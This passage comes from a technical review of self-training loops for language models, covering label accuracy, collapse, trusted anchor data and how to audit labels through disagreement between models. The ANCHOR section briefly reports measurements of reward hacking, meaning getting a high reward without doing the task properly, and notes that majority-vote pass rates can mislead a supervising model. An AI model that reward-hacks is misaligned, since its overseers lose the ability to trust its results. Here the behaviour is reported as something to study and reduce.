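Training began to fail at different levels of label accuracy in different models. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in round one, when 70.6% of its labels were right, but a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8% were. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels can't be the only cause. They suggest that training on self-written data may also reduce the model's variety or amplify its biases.

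Using one model for both roles made the labels even worse. According to Gemini, label accuracy fell from 63.4% in round one to 32.6% in round three, and the benchmark average fell from round one onwards. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Questions without a right answer

These audits assume that every question has a right answer. The questioner might ask for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 9. No such triangle exists, but a solver and a judge model might still put the numbers into the same formula, ignore the contradiction and agree on a result. The audit would then count the label as correct.

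In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited the questions themselves. They ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and drew 200 random questions from each of the first five rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, judged whether each question was valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The standard error of this difference is under 5 points, so sampling error can't explain the drop.

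The filter lowered the share of valid questions. Only 27.64% of the round-five questions that passed it were valid. For the share to fall this far, an invalid question must have been about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. This is probably because the filter drops clear questions that the solver has learned to answer consistently and keeps contradictory ones that it still answers inconsistently.

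The filter does not provide the quality control that Huang and colleagues hoped for, but removing it lowered R-Zero's average score from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. The filter also removes questions that are too easy to teach the solver anything, and in the early rounds this benefit may have outweighed the harm from invalid questions.

To find out whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the original version. For the second version, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible.

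The model trained on the repaired questions and the one trained on the originals did about equally well at first but finished with benchmark averages of 49.91 and 46.54. The untrained model had scored 46.17, so training on the original questions added only 0.37 points. This is good evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline. However, repaired questions are also more likely to get correct labels, so better labels may explain part of the difference.

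Repetition was another problem. R-Zero groups questions by shared wording and sets each question's penalty to its group's share of the batch, so it misses exercises repeated in different words. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from round five, three types of exercise made up 59.5%, and R-Zero had split the most common type into 22 groups. If one type filled 40% of a batch, each of its questions would get a penalty of 0.4 if they were all in one group, but less than 0.02 if they were split evenly into 22.

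### R-Quest

Before the loop begins, Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject bad questions. GPT-5.6 Sol judged questions from five rounds of R-Zero and supplied answers to the valid ones. The solver then trained on 1,943 of these questions, earning one point for a correct answer or a correct rejection and losing half a point for rejecting a valid question. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead adds human-written problems to an R-Zero loop.

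Within the loop, the solver first checks each new question nine times. If most of the checks find a flaw, the question is discarded and the questioner receives a penalty. A frozen copy of the original model then compares the question with eight others from the same batch, and the questioner gets no reward if any of them is the same exercise. If one type of exercise makes up 10% of the batch, a question of that type passes 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>). At 30%, it passes 6% of the time. The solver still trains on its own majority votes, but a tenth of its training data comes from the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol judged.

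Both methods ran for ten rounds from the same 4-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark average | 49.10 (round 3) | 51.92 (round 10) |
| Benchmark average in round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct labels on valid questions in round 10 | 2.06% | 54.69% |

By round ten, R-Zero's score had fallen far below the untrained model's 46.17. Its label accuracy was 2.06%, which is consistent with two correct answers out of 97. But the share of valid questions had risen from 39.5% in round five to 49.0%, so an auditor who tracked only validity would have seen an apparent recovery.

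Removing the validity check made R-Quest collapse in the later rounds, while removing the repetition check caused a smaller decline that left it above the untrained model. A stricter repetition check, with 16 comparisons instead of eight, lowered the benchmark scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

R-Quest's solver is far from reliable at identifying valid questions. On 297 held-out questions, the round-ten version rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones, and its average accuracy across the valid and invalid groups was 72.9%, so it must have accepted only about 59.5% of the valid ones. Rejecting so many valid questions is tolerable when the questioner can always write more, but it could remove whole kinds of difficult question from the training data.

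### A stronger model as the auditor

The validity rates are based only on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, because no person checked the 200-question samples. Li and colleagues report human review only for the dataset used to train the solver to reject bad questions, and only for cases the model reviewers flagged as unresolved.

The grading model's mistakes are unlikely to explain why the share of questions it judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. If its round-one verdicts were right and the true share stayed the same, it would have had to reject almost half of the valid questions in round five. That seems implausible for a leading model grading problems written by a 4-billion-parameter one.

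The exact level is less certain. A question that GPT-5.6 Sol "cannot judge reliably" counts as invalid under the instructions for labelling the solver's training data. If the audits used the same rule, some questions may have failed because they were hard. A mathematician could test this by rechecking a random sample of the rejected questions.

Another weakness in the evidence for R-Quest is that GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled the data that taught the solver what counts as invalid and later graded the questions R-Quest produced. R-Quest could therefore score well partly by learning to match that model's judgments, including its mistakes. The benchmark results are better evidence because they rely on existing answer keys, and another model checks only whether two answers are equivalent.

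A stronger judge is available only because the audited model is small. A developer bootstrapping its best model has no such judge, so Dorner and colleagues' limit on how much expert work a judge can save would usually apply.

### How early each check gave warning

Yang and colleagues recommend separately measuring the quality of a model's training problems, the reliability of its feedback and its ability. In R-Zero, nearly a quarter of the questions were invalid in round one and label accuracy was already falling in round two, but the benchmark average didn't fall until round four.

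Stopping when label accuracy first fell would have given up little, because the benchmark average rose by only about one point between rounds one and three and fell by more than twice that in round four. But as in the Bash experiment, a loop can still work when its labels are poor. In round ten of R-Quest, almost half of the labels on valid questions were wrong, yet the solver had its best benchmark average of the run.

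Internal signals gave no comparable early warning. In the DAPO run, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence jumped at the same time as accuracy collapsed. Both can be recorded without extra work and can trigger an immediate stop, but a high reward alone does not show that accuracy has collapsed. On the easy third of DAPO, the reward quickly settled near 0.9 while held-out accuracy stayed high. In R-Zero, average agreement on the training questions is little help in detecting drift, because the filter keeps it in the middle range regardless of whether the answers are correct.

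Rahman and colleagues recommend watching for when the training reward stops rising. If held-out accuracy is also flat, further training is unlikely to help. They define the plateau as starting at the first step where the reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the whole run, so a developer can locate it exactly only after the run ends. On mathematics problems, their Llama model's reward curves were also nearly identical whether few or most of the labels were wrong.

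## Experiments that add trusted labels to the training loop

R-Quest stayed stable partly because a tenth of its training data came from questions that a stronger model had judged. Developers without a stronger model have to get their anchors from people, documents or exact checks, and they need to know how many anchors a training loop needs. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 mix anchors into the training data and compare the result with a loop that has none. Most measure success by benchmark scores, and only a few also track label accuracy.

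### R-Few

R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, adds anchors to both halves of an R-Zero loop. The anchors are a random sample from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

1. Each time the questioner writes a question, it sees between zero and five anchors as examples. With zero examples, it works as in R-Zero.
2. The solver tries the new questions and the anchors several times, and the loop keeps those of medium difficulty, with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7.
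3. The solver trains on both kinds of question, with extra weight on the anchors. The label for a new question is still the solver's own majority vote.

In each of the loop's ten iterations, the questioner trains for five steps and the solver for ten. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning for two Qwen3 models.

| Training | Trusted answers | 4B model | 8B model |
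|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | taken from documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The 1% and 5% are shares of WebInstruct, not audit rates for the bootstrapped labels. The anchors could also make up a larger share of the training data than 1% or 5%. The solver trained for 100 steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts questions, training had 51,200 question slots, and using each of the 11,600 anchors once would have filled 23% of them.

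In the 4B model, the first 2,300 anchors added 1.7 points to R-Zero's score and the next 9,300 added 0.8. In the 8B model, the gains were 1.4 and 1.6, so the results don't show a point where more anchors stop helping. The 8B model's lead over General-Reasoner, which trained on the whole collection, comes from one competition benchmark, AMC, where it was 7.5 points ahead. General-Reasoner was ahead by an average of 0.1 points on the other eight benchmarks.

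SPICE writes questions from a large collection of documents and takes each answer from the source text, so every label has some outside support. It scored higher than R-Few with the 4B model and between the two versions of R-Few with the 8B model. The SPICE scores come from a separate report, while the R-Zero scores come from R-Few's own runs, so a gap of 0.7 points may only reflect different set-ups. Still, documents look like a reasonable substitute for human labels in subjects where the answers are already written down.

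### What the ablations and drift measurements cover

An ablation removes one part of a method to find out how much it contributes. With the 8B model and 5% anchors, the R-Few researchers removed three parts in turn:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Questioner not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No warm-up to teach the questioner the output format | 69.1 | 37.9 |
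| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

(The paper's text puts the loss from not training the questioner at 1.9 and 1.0 points. Those are the table's figures for removing the warm-up.)

None of these versions removes the anchors. The comparison with R-Zero doesn't isolate them either, because R-Few also added the warm-up. Leaving out the warm-up lowered the mathematics score by 1.9 points, while cutting the anchors from 5% to 1% lowered it by 1.3. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained only on the 2,300 or 11,600 anchors, which would have helped to separate the anchors' direct training effect from their effect on the loop.

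The drift analysis measures the questions. R-Zero's questions became repetitive in the first 50 steps, as a measure of varied wording fell from 35 to below 20. The measure then recovered, but mainly because the questions had become very long. R-Few's questions stayed stable in length and variety. This is good evidence that a few human examples keep the questioner from degenerating.

It gives little evidence about whether the labels were right. To measure difficulty, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions from different stages of training and counted how often the original 8B model disagreed. Difficulty rose in both loops, but a contradictory question could also count as difficult. Comparing Gemini's answers with the solver's majority votes would have estimated label accuracy, as in the audits of R-Zero.

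### EasyRL and harder problems

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured label accuracy in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*. Their method, EasyRL, comes close to the situation bootstrapping is meant for, because the anchors are easy and the unlabelled problems are hard. They used 20,000 mathematics problems rated for difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave the model the answers to 2,000 problems rated 3.0 to 4.5, and withheld the answers to the other 18,000, rated 5.0 to 10.0, to measure label accuracy.

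1. The model trains on the 2,000 anchors.
2. It answers each hard problem twice. If the answers match, the shared answer becomes the label.
3. If they differ, the model looks at both and either picks one or solves the problem again. The loop keeps the 30% of these problems with the lowest uncertainty and postpones the rest.
4. The model trains on the anchors and the newly selected labels, then returns to the postponed problems.

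For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three rounds went as follows:

| Round | New labels selected | Anchors as share of training data | Label accuracy, all hard problems | Label accuracy, newly selected problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,483 | 21% | 31.9% | same as for all |
| 2 | 4,078 | 33% | 37.1% | 24.7% |
| 3 | 2,284 | 47% | 38.3% | 13.8% |

Label accuracy over the whole pool rose in every round, and it also rose for a 7B Qwen model (from 41.1% to 46.5%) and a 3B Llama model (from 17.7% to 25.3%). This is evidence that bootstrapped labels don't have to get worse as a loop continues, because a better model can give better labels when the problems stay the same.

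However, the labels that entered training got worse, because the loop took the problems it was most certain about first. By round three, about 14% of the new labels were right for each of the three models. If that figure applies to the 2,284 labels the 1.5B model trained on, about 310 of them were right. An audit of the whole pool would have shown an improvement and missed that the accuracy of new batches fell by more than half.

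The average across five benchmarks still rose from 37.1 in round one to 40.3 in round three, but 2 points of that gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The score there rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, or three more correct answers. The five-benchmark average was 40.4 in round four and 39.5 in round five. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors in the labels had accumulated.

Because the anchors stayed in every round and the batches shrank, almost half of the round-three training data was trusted. The headline figure of 10% is the anchors' share of all 20,000 problems, so it doesn't show that a loop can run safely on 90% bootstrapped data.

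### Varying the number of anchors

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of true labels. The table compares EasyRL with ordinary training on the same labels alone, by average score on the five mathematics benchmarks.

| True labels | 1.5B, labels alone | 1.5B, EasyRL | 7B, labels alone | 7B, EasyRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (1%) | 34.3 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| 1,000 (5%) | 34.9 | 39.7 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
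| 2,000 (10%) | 35.7 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| 4,000 (20%) | 35.1 | 40.9 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| 6,000 (30%) | 37.1 | 40.7 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| 20,000 (100%) | 39.5 | – | 49.5 | – |

Bootstrapping helped at every anchor share, which the R-Few comparison couldn't establish, but the results show no clear threshold. Two hundred anchors gave most of the benefit, and the 7B model did worse with 4,000 or 6,000 than with 2,000. At the 10% share, it beat full supervision by 1.1 points, but two extra AIME problems account for 1.3 points, more than its entire lead. The detailed label accuracies cover only the 10% setting, so they don't show whether 200 anchors kept the labels as accurate as 2,000 did.

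### Choosing which bootstrapped labels to keep

Simply mixing anchors with bootstrapped labels often helps very little. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 true labels, and it averaged 39.4 on six mathematics benchmarks. When they added 3,000 problems with rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence, the average was between 39.2 and 40.0, depending on the reward.

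Their method, TraPO, uses the anchors to decide which of the other problems to trust. In each pass through the data, it records the share of sampled answers that match the label. For an anchor the label is the true answer, and for other problems it is the majority vote. A problem enters training if its record over time resembles the average record of the trusted problems. This raised the score to 42.6, close to the 43.1 from 4,000 true labels. With 4,000 true labels and 12,000 bootstrapped ones, TraPO scored 45.6, compared with 45.5 for 45,000 true labels. (The abstract claims a win on every benchmark, but TraPO was behind on two of the six, AIME 2024 and AMC.)

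The similarity score is a useful sign of correctness on average. Accuracy was over 40% higher for the tenth of problems most similar to the anchors than for the least similar tenth. However, if the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample from the first pass onwards, the recorded share is 100% throughout, just as it is for a problem the model always gets right. TraPO therefore can't distinguish a fully self-consistent error from a correct answer, even with perfect anchors.

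In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which problems most need a true label. They trained three Qwen3 models on the DAPO problems, using true answers for 20% of the problems.

| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, where the vote is most misleading, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
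| 20% true, chosen by CARE, doubtful votes dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

With random selection, thousands of true labels made almost no difference to the score, and the run still collapsed. Training on the 20% alone, without votes, worked better. In a separate comparison, removing the wrong votes kept training stable, so the wrong labels seem to have caused the collapse. Label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, so an audit of the votes could have given a warning.

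The third row of the table measures how misleading a vote is by comparing each answer's advantage under the vote with its advantage under the true label. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

- If 15 is correct, the vote pushes every answer in the wrong direction. The distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.7, the largest possible for eight answers.
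- If none of the eight answers is correct, the true label gives no push at all, and the distance is 2.8.
- If 12 is correct, the distance is zero.

The distance is also zero if all eight answers are 12 and 12 is wrong, because neither label then gives any push.

Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so CARE trains two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's internal activations, the spread of answers and their lengths. One identifies votes that are probably right. The other ranks the remaining problems by how misleading the vote is likely to be, and the highest-ranked problems, equal to 20% of the batch, get true labels. CARE drops the rest. In the best setting for the 4B model, it kept votes for 25% of the problems, so 44% of the training labels were true labels. When 40% of the batch got true labels, the 1.7B model matched full supervision.

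This uses labels efficiently for training but is a poor way to collect them for an audit, because CARE gives no reason to request a label for a problem on which the model's answers all agree but are wrong.

Other methods also use anchors to judge the rest of the data. *GeoMin* (2026) compares features of right and wrong answers on labelled problems, then uses the differences to judge self-assigned rewards on other problems. It reports better results than full supervision while using 10% of the labels. *DE-Venus* (2026) selects problems, constructs missing labels and corrects noisy ones in one framework.

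### How much original data prevents model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality in models that train mainly on the output of earlier models. A small calculation shows why the amount of original data needed to prevent it depends on the type of error. Suppose a model estimates a single number by averaging its training labels. Its own labels equal its current estimate plus an error *δ* that is the same in every round. If a share *q* of each round's labels is trusted and correct, the total error *B* follows

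*B*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *q*)(*B*<sub>*t*</sub> + *δ*)

Without anchors, the error grows by *δ* every round. With anchors, it settles at *δ*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

| Trusted share of training labels | Error after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99*δ* |
| 10% | 9*δ* |
| 20% | 4*δ* |
| 50% | *δ* |

Any fixed share of anchors limits how large the error can grow, but with a small share that limit is high. A 1% share may be enough when *δ* is 0.1%, but even a 20% share is too small when *δ* is 5%.

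Developers can also keep all the old data and add an equal batch of new labels each round, as Lee and colleagues did in a similar way for addition. The estimate then changes in round *n* by only 1/*n* of the new batch's error. If those errors are scattered, with average zero and variance *σ*² per batch, the variance of the estimate is

*σ*²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

This never exceeds 1.65*σ*², even though the original data's share of the total shrinks towards zero. A shared error *δ* instead adds up to *δ*(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which grows without limit but slowly, reaching about 4.2*δ* after 100 rounds. Keeping the original data can therefore limit scattered errors while a systematic error continues to grow.

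The calculation assumes that the problems don't get harder and that every anchor corrects the same error that the bootstrapped labels introduce. The second assumption is less likely to hold for language models. An anchor about geometry may not correct an error about probability, so even when half of a dataset's labels are trusted, there may be none that correct a particular error.

### A supervisor that gives no answers

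*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds outside supervision to a self-training loop through a separate language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, rather than through trusted answers. This model reviews the loop's tasks, plans, reasoning and outputs, along with statistics on how many answers passed the loop's own check. It describes problems without giving solutions, and a summary of its comments goes into the loop's instructions for the next step.

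The researchers tried this on R-Zero and on Absolute Zero, a similar loop that checks its answers by running code. Safety mostly improved. On R-Zero's 4B model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 16.0% to 10.0%, and resistance to reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task properly) rose from 29.3% to 53.7% on one test. With fixed safety instructions and no supervisor, the figures were 14.1% and 39.0%, so the supervisor's comments seem to have helped.

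Mathematics scores rose for three of the six models and fell for the other three. With R-Zero, the 4B model's score fell from 39.1 to 37.3 and the 8B model's rose from 44.7 to 44.9. When Shi and colleagues varied the chance that the supervisor reviewed each stage, the benefit levelled off once that chance reached 30% to 40%. This range describes how often a supervisor comments, so it doesn't estimate how many labels an auditor should check.

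Removing the comments on pass rates caused the largest loss, averaging 14.3% across five measures. In R-Zero, passing means agreeing with the majority vote, so the pass rate can look good even when the majority is systematically wrong, which could mislead a supervisor that relies on it. ANCHOR may help prevent unsafe behaviour, but the evidence for it doesn't include measurements of label accuracy.

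### From higher scores to fewer systematic errors

These experiments suggest that a few hundred to a few thousand anchors can improve a loop's benchmark scores, especially if the loop also discards doubtful labels. Higher scores don't establish that so few anchors prevent systematic errors. In EasyRL, the average score rose while the accuracy of the new labels fell below 15%, so a good score can't replace a check of the labels.

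A small set of anchors may contain too few examples of a rare error to correct it. Suppose a systematic error affects one problem in 1,000. A random sample of 2,320 anchors contains 2.3 such problems on average and has a 10% chance of containing none. Even two or three may have too little effect on training to outweigh the thousands of bootstrapped labels that repeat the error.

The gap is worse if the anchors are all easy. For the carry model, 2,000 correct sums in which no column adds up to 9 would agree with the faulty rule, so training on them would not change it. Consistent with this, R-Few found that anchors sampled from a single subject usually helped most in that subject, although mathematics anchors helped broadly. Someone who wants anchors to correct an error has to include problems on which the error appears, and so has to know or guess what it is.

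An independent check still needs held-out anchors, especially with methods such as CARE and TraPO, which also use their training anchors to choose the rest of the data. A loop with 2,320 anchors could set aside 300 of them at random before the first round. Training would lose little, since Yu and colleagues got most of their benefit from 200 anchors. Testing on 300 problems would measure accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, enough to detect a fall like the one from 31.9% to 13.8%.

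But the held-out anchors must resemble the problems the loop labels. EasyRL's easy anchors could not have revealed that fall, because it happened on problems rated around 7. In a loop like R-Few, the model writes new questions every round, so experts would also have to answer a fresh sample of those questions.

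## Measuring disagreement as problems get harder

Experts can answer only a sample of each new batch of problems, but a second model can attempt all of them. Comparing its answers with the first model's reveals some errors without any ground truth, because when the two models disagree on a problem with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 problems and disagree on 200. They have made at least 200 errors between them, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The exact relation is

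average error rate = (*D* + *D*<sub>both</sub>)/2 + *S*

*D* is the share of problems on which the models disagree, *D*<sub>both</sub> is the share on which they give two different wrong answers, and *S* is the share on which they give the same wrong answer. Without a trusted answer, an auditor can observe only *D*. The two models could both be right on all 800 problems where they agree, or both be wrong on all of them, so *D* gives only a lower bound on their average error rate, which could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

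The floor applies to the average of the two models. All 200 errors could belong to the comparison model, in which case every bootstrapped label might be right. With more models, only one group of agreeing models can be right on any problem, so the number of correct models is at most the size of the largest group. If ten models split into groups of six, three and one, at least four of them are wrong.

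### When disagreement equals the error rate

Disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate and, under one condition, also estimates the rate itself. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and compared their predictions on unlabelled test images. When the two networks had different training images and different random starting points, their error rate was 33.6% and they disagreed on 34.8% of the images. When they were trained on the same images in a different order, their error rate was 33.5% and they disagreed on 30.2%.

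The proof assumes that a large group of such networks is calibrated, meaning that the share of networks voting for an answer matches how often that answer is right. With two classes, cats and dogs, it works like this:

1. Take all the images that a share *q* of the networks labels "cat". Two networks picked at random disagree on such an image with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).
2. If the group is calibrated, a share *q* of these images really are cats.
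3. A random network is wrong on a cat with probability 1 − *q* and on a dog with probability *q*. Its error rate is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is also 2*q*(1 − *q*).

When *q* is 0.8, both rates are 32%. If only half of those images are cats, the error rate is 50%, while disagreement stays at 32%.

The condition is strictest when *q* is 1, because the networks must then be right whenever they all agree. The theorem therefore assumes that the copies never all make the same error, which is the kind of error an audit most needs to find. The equality also holds only for the overall error rate. Jiang and colleagues note that some images produce more disagreement than error and others less, and that these differences cancel out. A correct estimate of the error rate therefore doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

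Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. An auditor needs correct labels to check calibration on the new data, and could use those labels to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Kirsch and Gal also point out that the expected disagreement is the group's own prediction of its error rate, so it is another measure of the model's confidence.

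They tested 25 networks on images like those in training and on a set that included images from another source. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on the second set, but the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of photographs, art, cartoons or sketches and tested them on another. The equality roughly held for most combinations if the networks were pretrained on a large image collection, but it failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches. Disagreement may thus be a useful sign of change even when it is a poor estimate of the error rate.

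A bootstrapping loop moves to harder problems every round, so good calibration at one difficulty level is weak evidence of good calibration at the next. Model copies trained on the same bootstrapped labels can also learn the same mistakes, as probably happened in Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

### Errors that a model repeats

Resampling one model takes less compute than training a second, but it can't detect self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples. To test for these errors, Tan and colleagues drew 15 extra samples at a temperature of 0.5, which produces fairly little variation, and treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. A higher temperature would probably make some of these errors inconsistent, so their measured frequency depends partly on the temperature.

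They measured this frequency in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors. If a model makes 10 self-consistent and 20 inconsistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger model halves only the inconsistent ones, the self-consistent share rises from a third to a half. Resampling would then make the improvement look bigger than it was.

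Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each test set contained only one type of error, and the sets had equal numbers of errors and correct answers for training. The table averages the results over the four models and both subjects. As before, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
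|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other subject | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model's probe | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe, trained on the same subject | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors, and the one based on spread did slightly worse than guessing. A probe on the model's own activations did best of the four, but it lost more accuracy when its training questions came from the other subject.

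The last row of each pair is Tan and colleagues' remedy, the cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe on the second model's activations scores that answer. The final score is

(1 − *λ*) · *s*<sub>own</sub> + *λ* · *s*<sub>second</sub>

where *s*<sub>own</sub> and *s*<sub>second</sub> are the two probes' error scores and *λ* is the weight that works best on a separate set of questions with known answers.

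The method works because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered science questions, its own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weight *λ* was 1, so the first model's probe contributed nothing.

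The largest gains came from much bigger second models, which a developer bootstrapping its best model won't have. The gain from the small Llama model is more relevant to that case, but it comes from a single comparison. The probes also need answers that people or other trusted sources have marked as right or wrong, so the method extends the use of existing anchors but doesn't replace them.

### Errors that models share

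Two models are a good check on each other only if they rarely make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average; random choice among the wrong options would have given 33%. Among 349 open models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

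Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and design. If two models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, comparing their answers misses errors on 12% of all questions.

The 60% is compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because the two studies selected questions differently. Kim and colleagues included only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, including questions the other model may have answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, which makes two wrong models more likely to choose the same one.

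These shared errors bias judge models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions the judge had missed.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a vote between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. On the other questions the vote got wrong, at least one model had the right answer, so an auditor who looked for any dissent would have flagged them.

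That approach can also flag many correct answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those. Their majority vote was wrong on 280 pairs in total. Checking every pair with any dissent would have caught 90% of these errors, but would have required checking 68% of the pairs.

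### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli summarizes shared errors as a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, their average varies as much as that of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. The denominator is the design effect that also applies to related test problems. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. More judges of the same kind can't raise it above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

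Hard questions could make the models' errors somewhat correlated even if the models had nothing else in common. Kohli therefore simulated judges that voted independently but had the real judges' error rates at each of three levels of difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with ten levels. Some of the "errors" may be defensible, though, since people disagreed on many of the sentence pairs.

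Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 judges. By the same formula, the panel had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on three language tasks. A different panel of 32 judges, which rated comments for toxicity, had 1.68.

The question in their title has a separate answer when the panel is used to estimate how opinion is divided. They compared the panel's split of votes with that of about 100 people per item. A random sample of *m* people has an average squared error of *J*/*m*, where *J* is the error for one person, so a panel with squared error *E* is as accurate as *J*/*E* people. The panel was as accurate as 0.454/0.197, or 2.3, people on the first task, and 3.75 and 3.45 people on the other two. Doubling the panel to 64 judges would add at most about 0.12 of a person, if the new judges resembled the old ones.

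Li, Yu and Li also measured how varied the judges' errors were, and by that measure the panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. This higher figure is a weaker guide to how far to trust the panel's verdict, because varied errors don't guarantee an accurate average.

The choice of judges matters more than their number. The researchers started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The best replacements raised the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. Because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, the small accuracy gains may partly be luck. An auditor would also need items with known answers to choose judges this way.

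A second judge that differs from the first only in its training seed gives a weak second opinion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two such judges, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Even a panel of ten different models had only 3.51 effective votes, including when all ten agreed.

### Reading the curve

An auditor can plot disagreement against difficulty level and look for changes. The table uses the carry model and an exact adding program to show why the curve is ambiguous. Each cell gives the figures for sums of 3, 10 and 20 digits.

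| Source of the labels | Comparison | Disagreement | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry model | Exact program | 9%, 35%, 60% | 9%, 35%, 60% |
| Exact program | Carry model | 9%, 35%, 60% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Carry model | Copy of the carry model | 0%, 0%, 0% | 9%, 35%, 60% |
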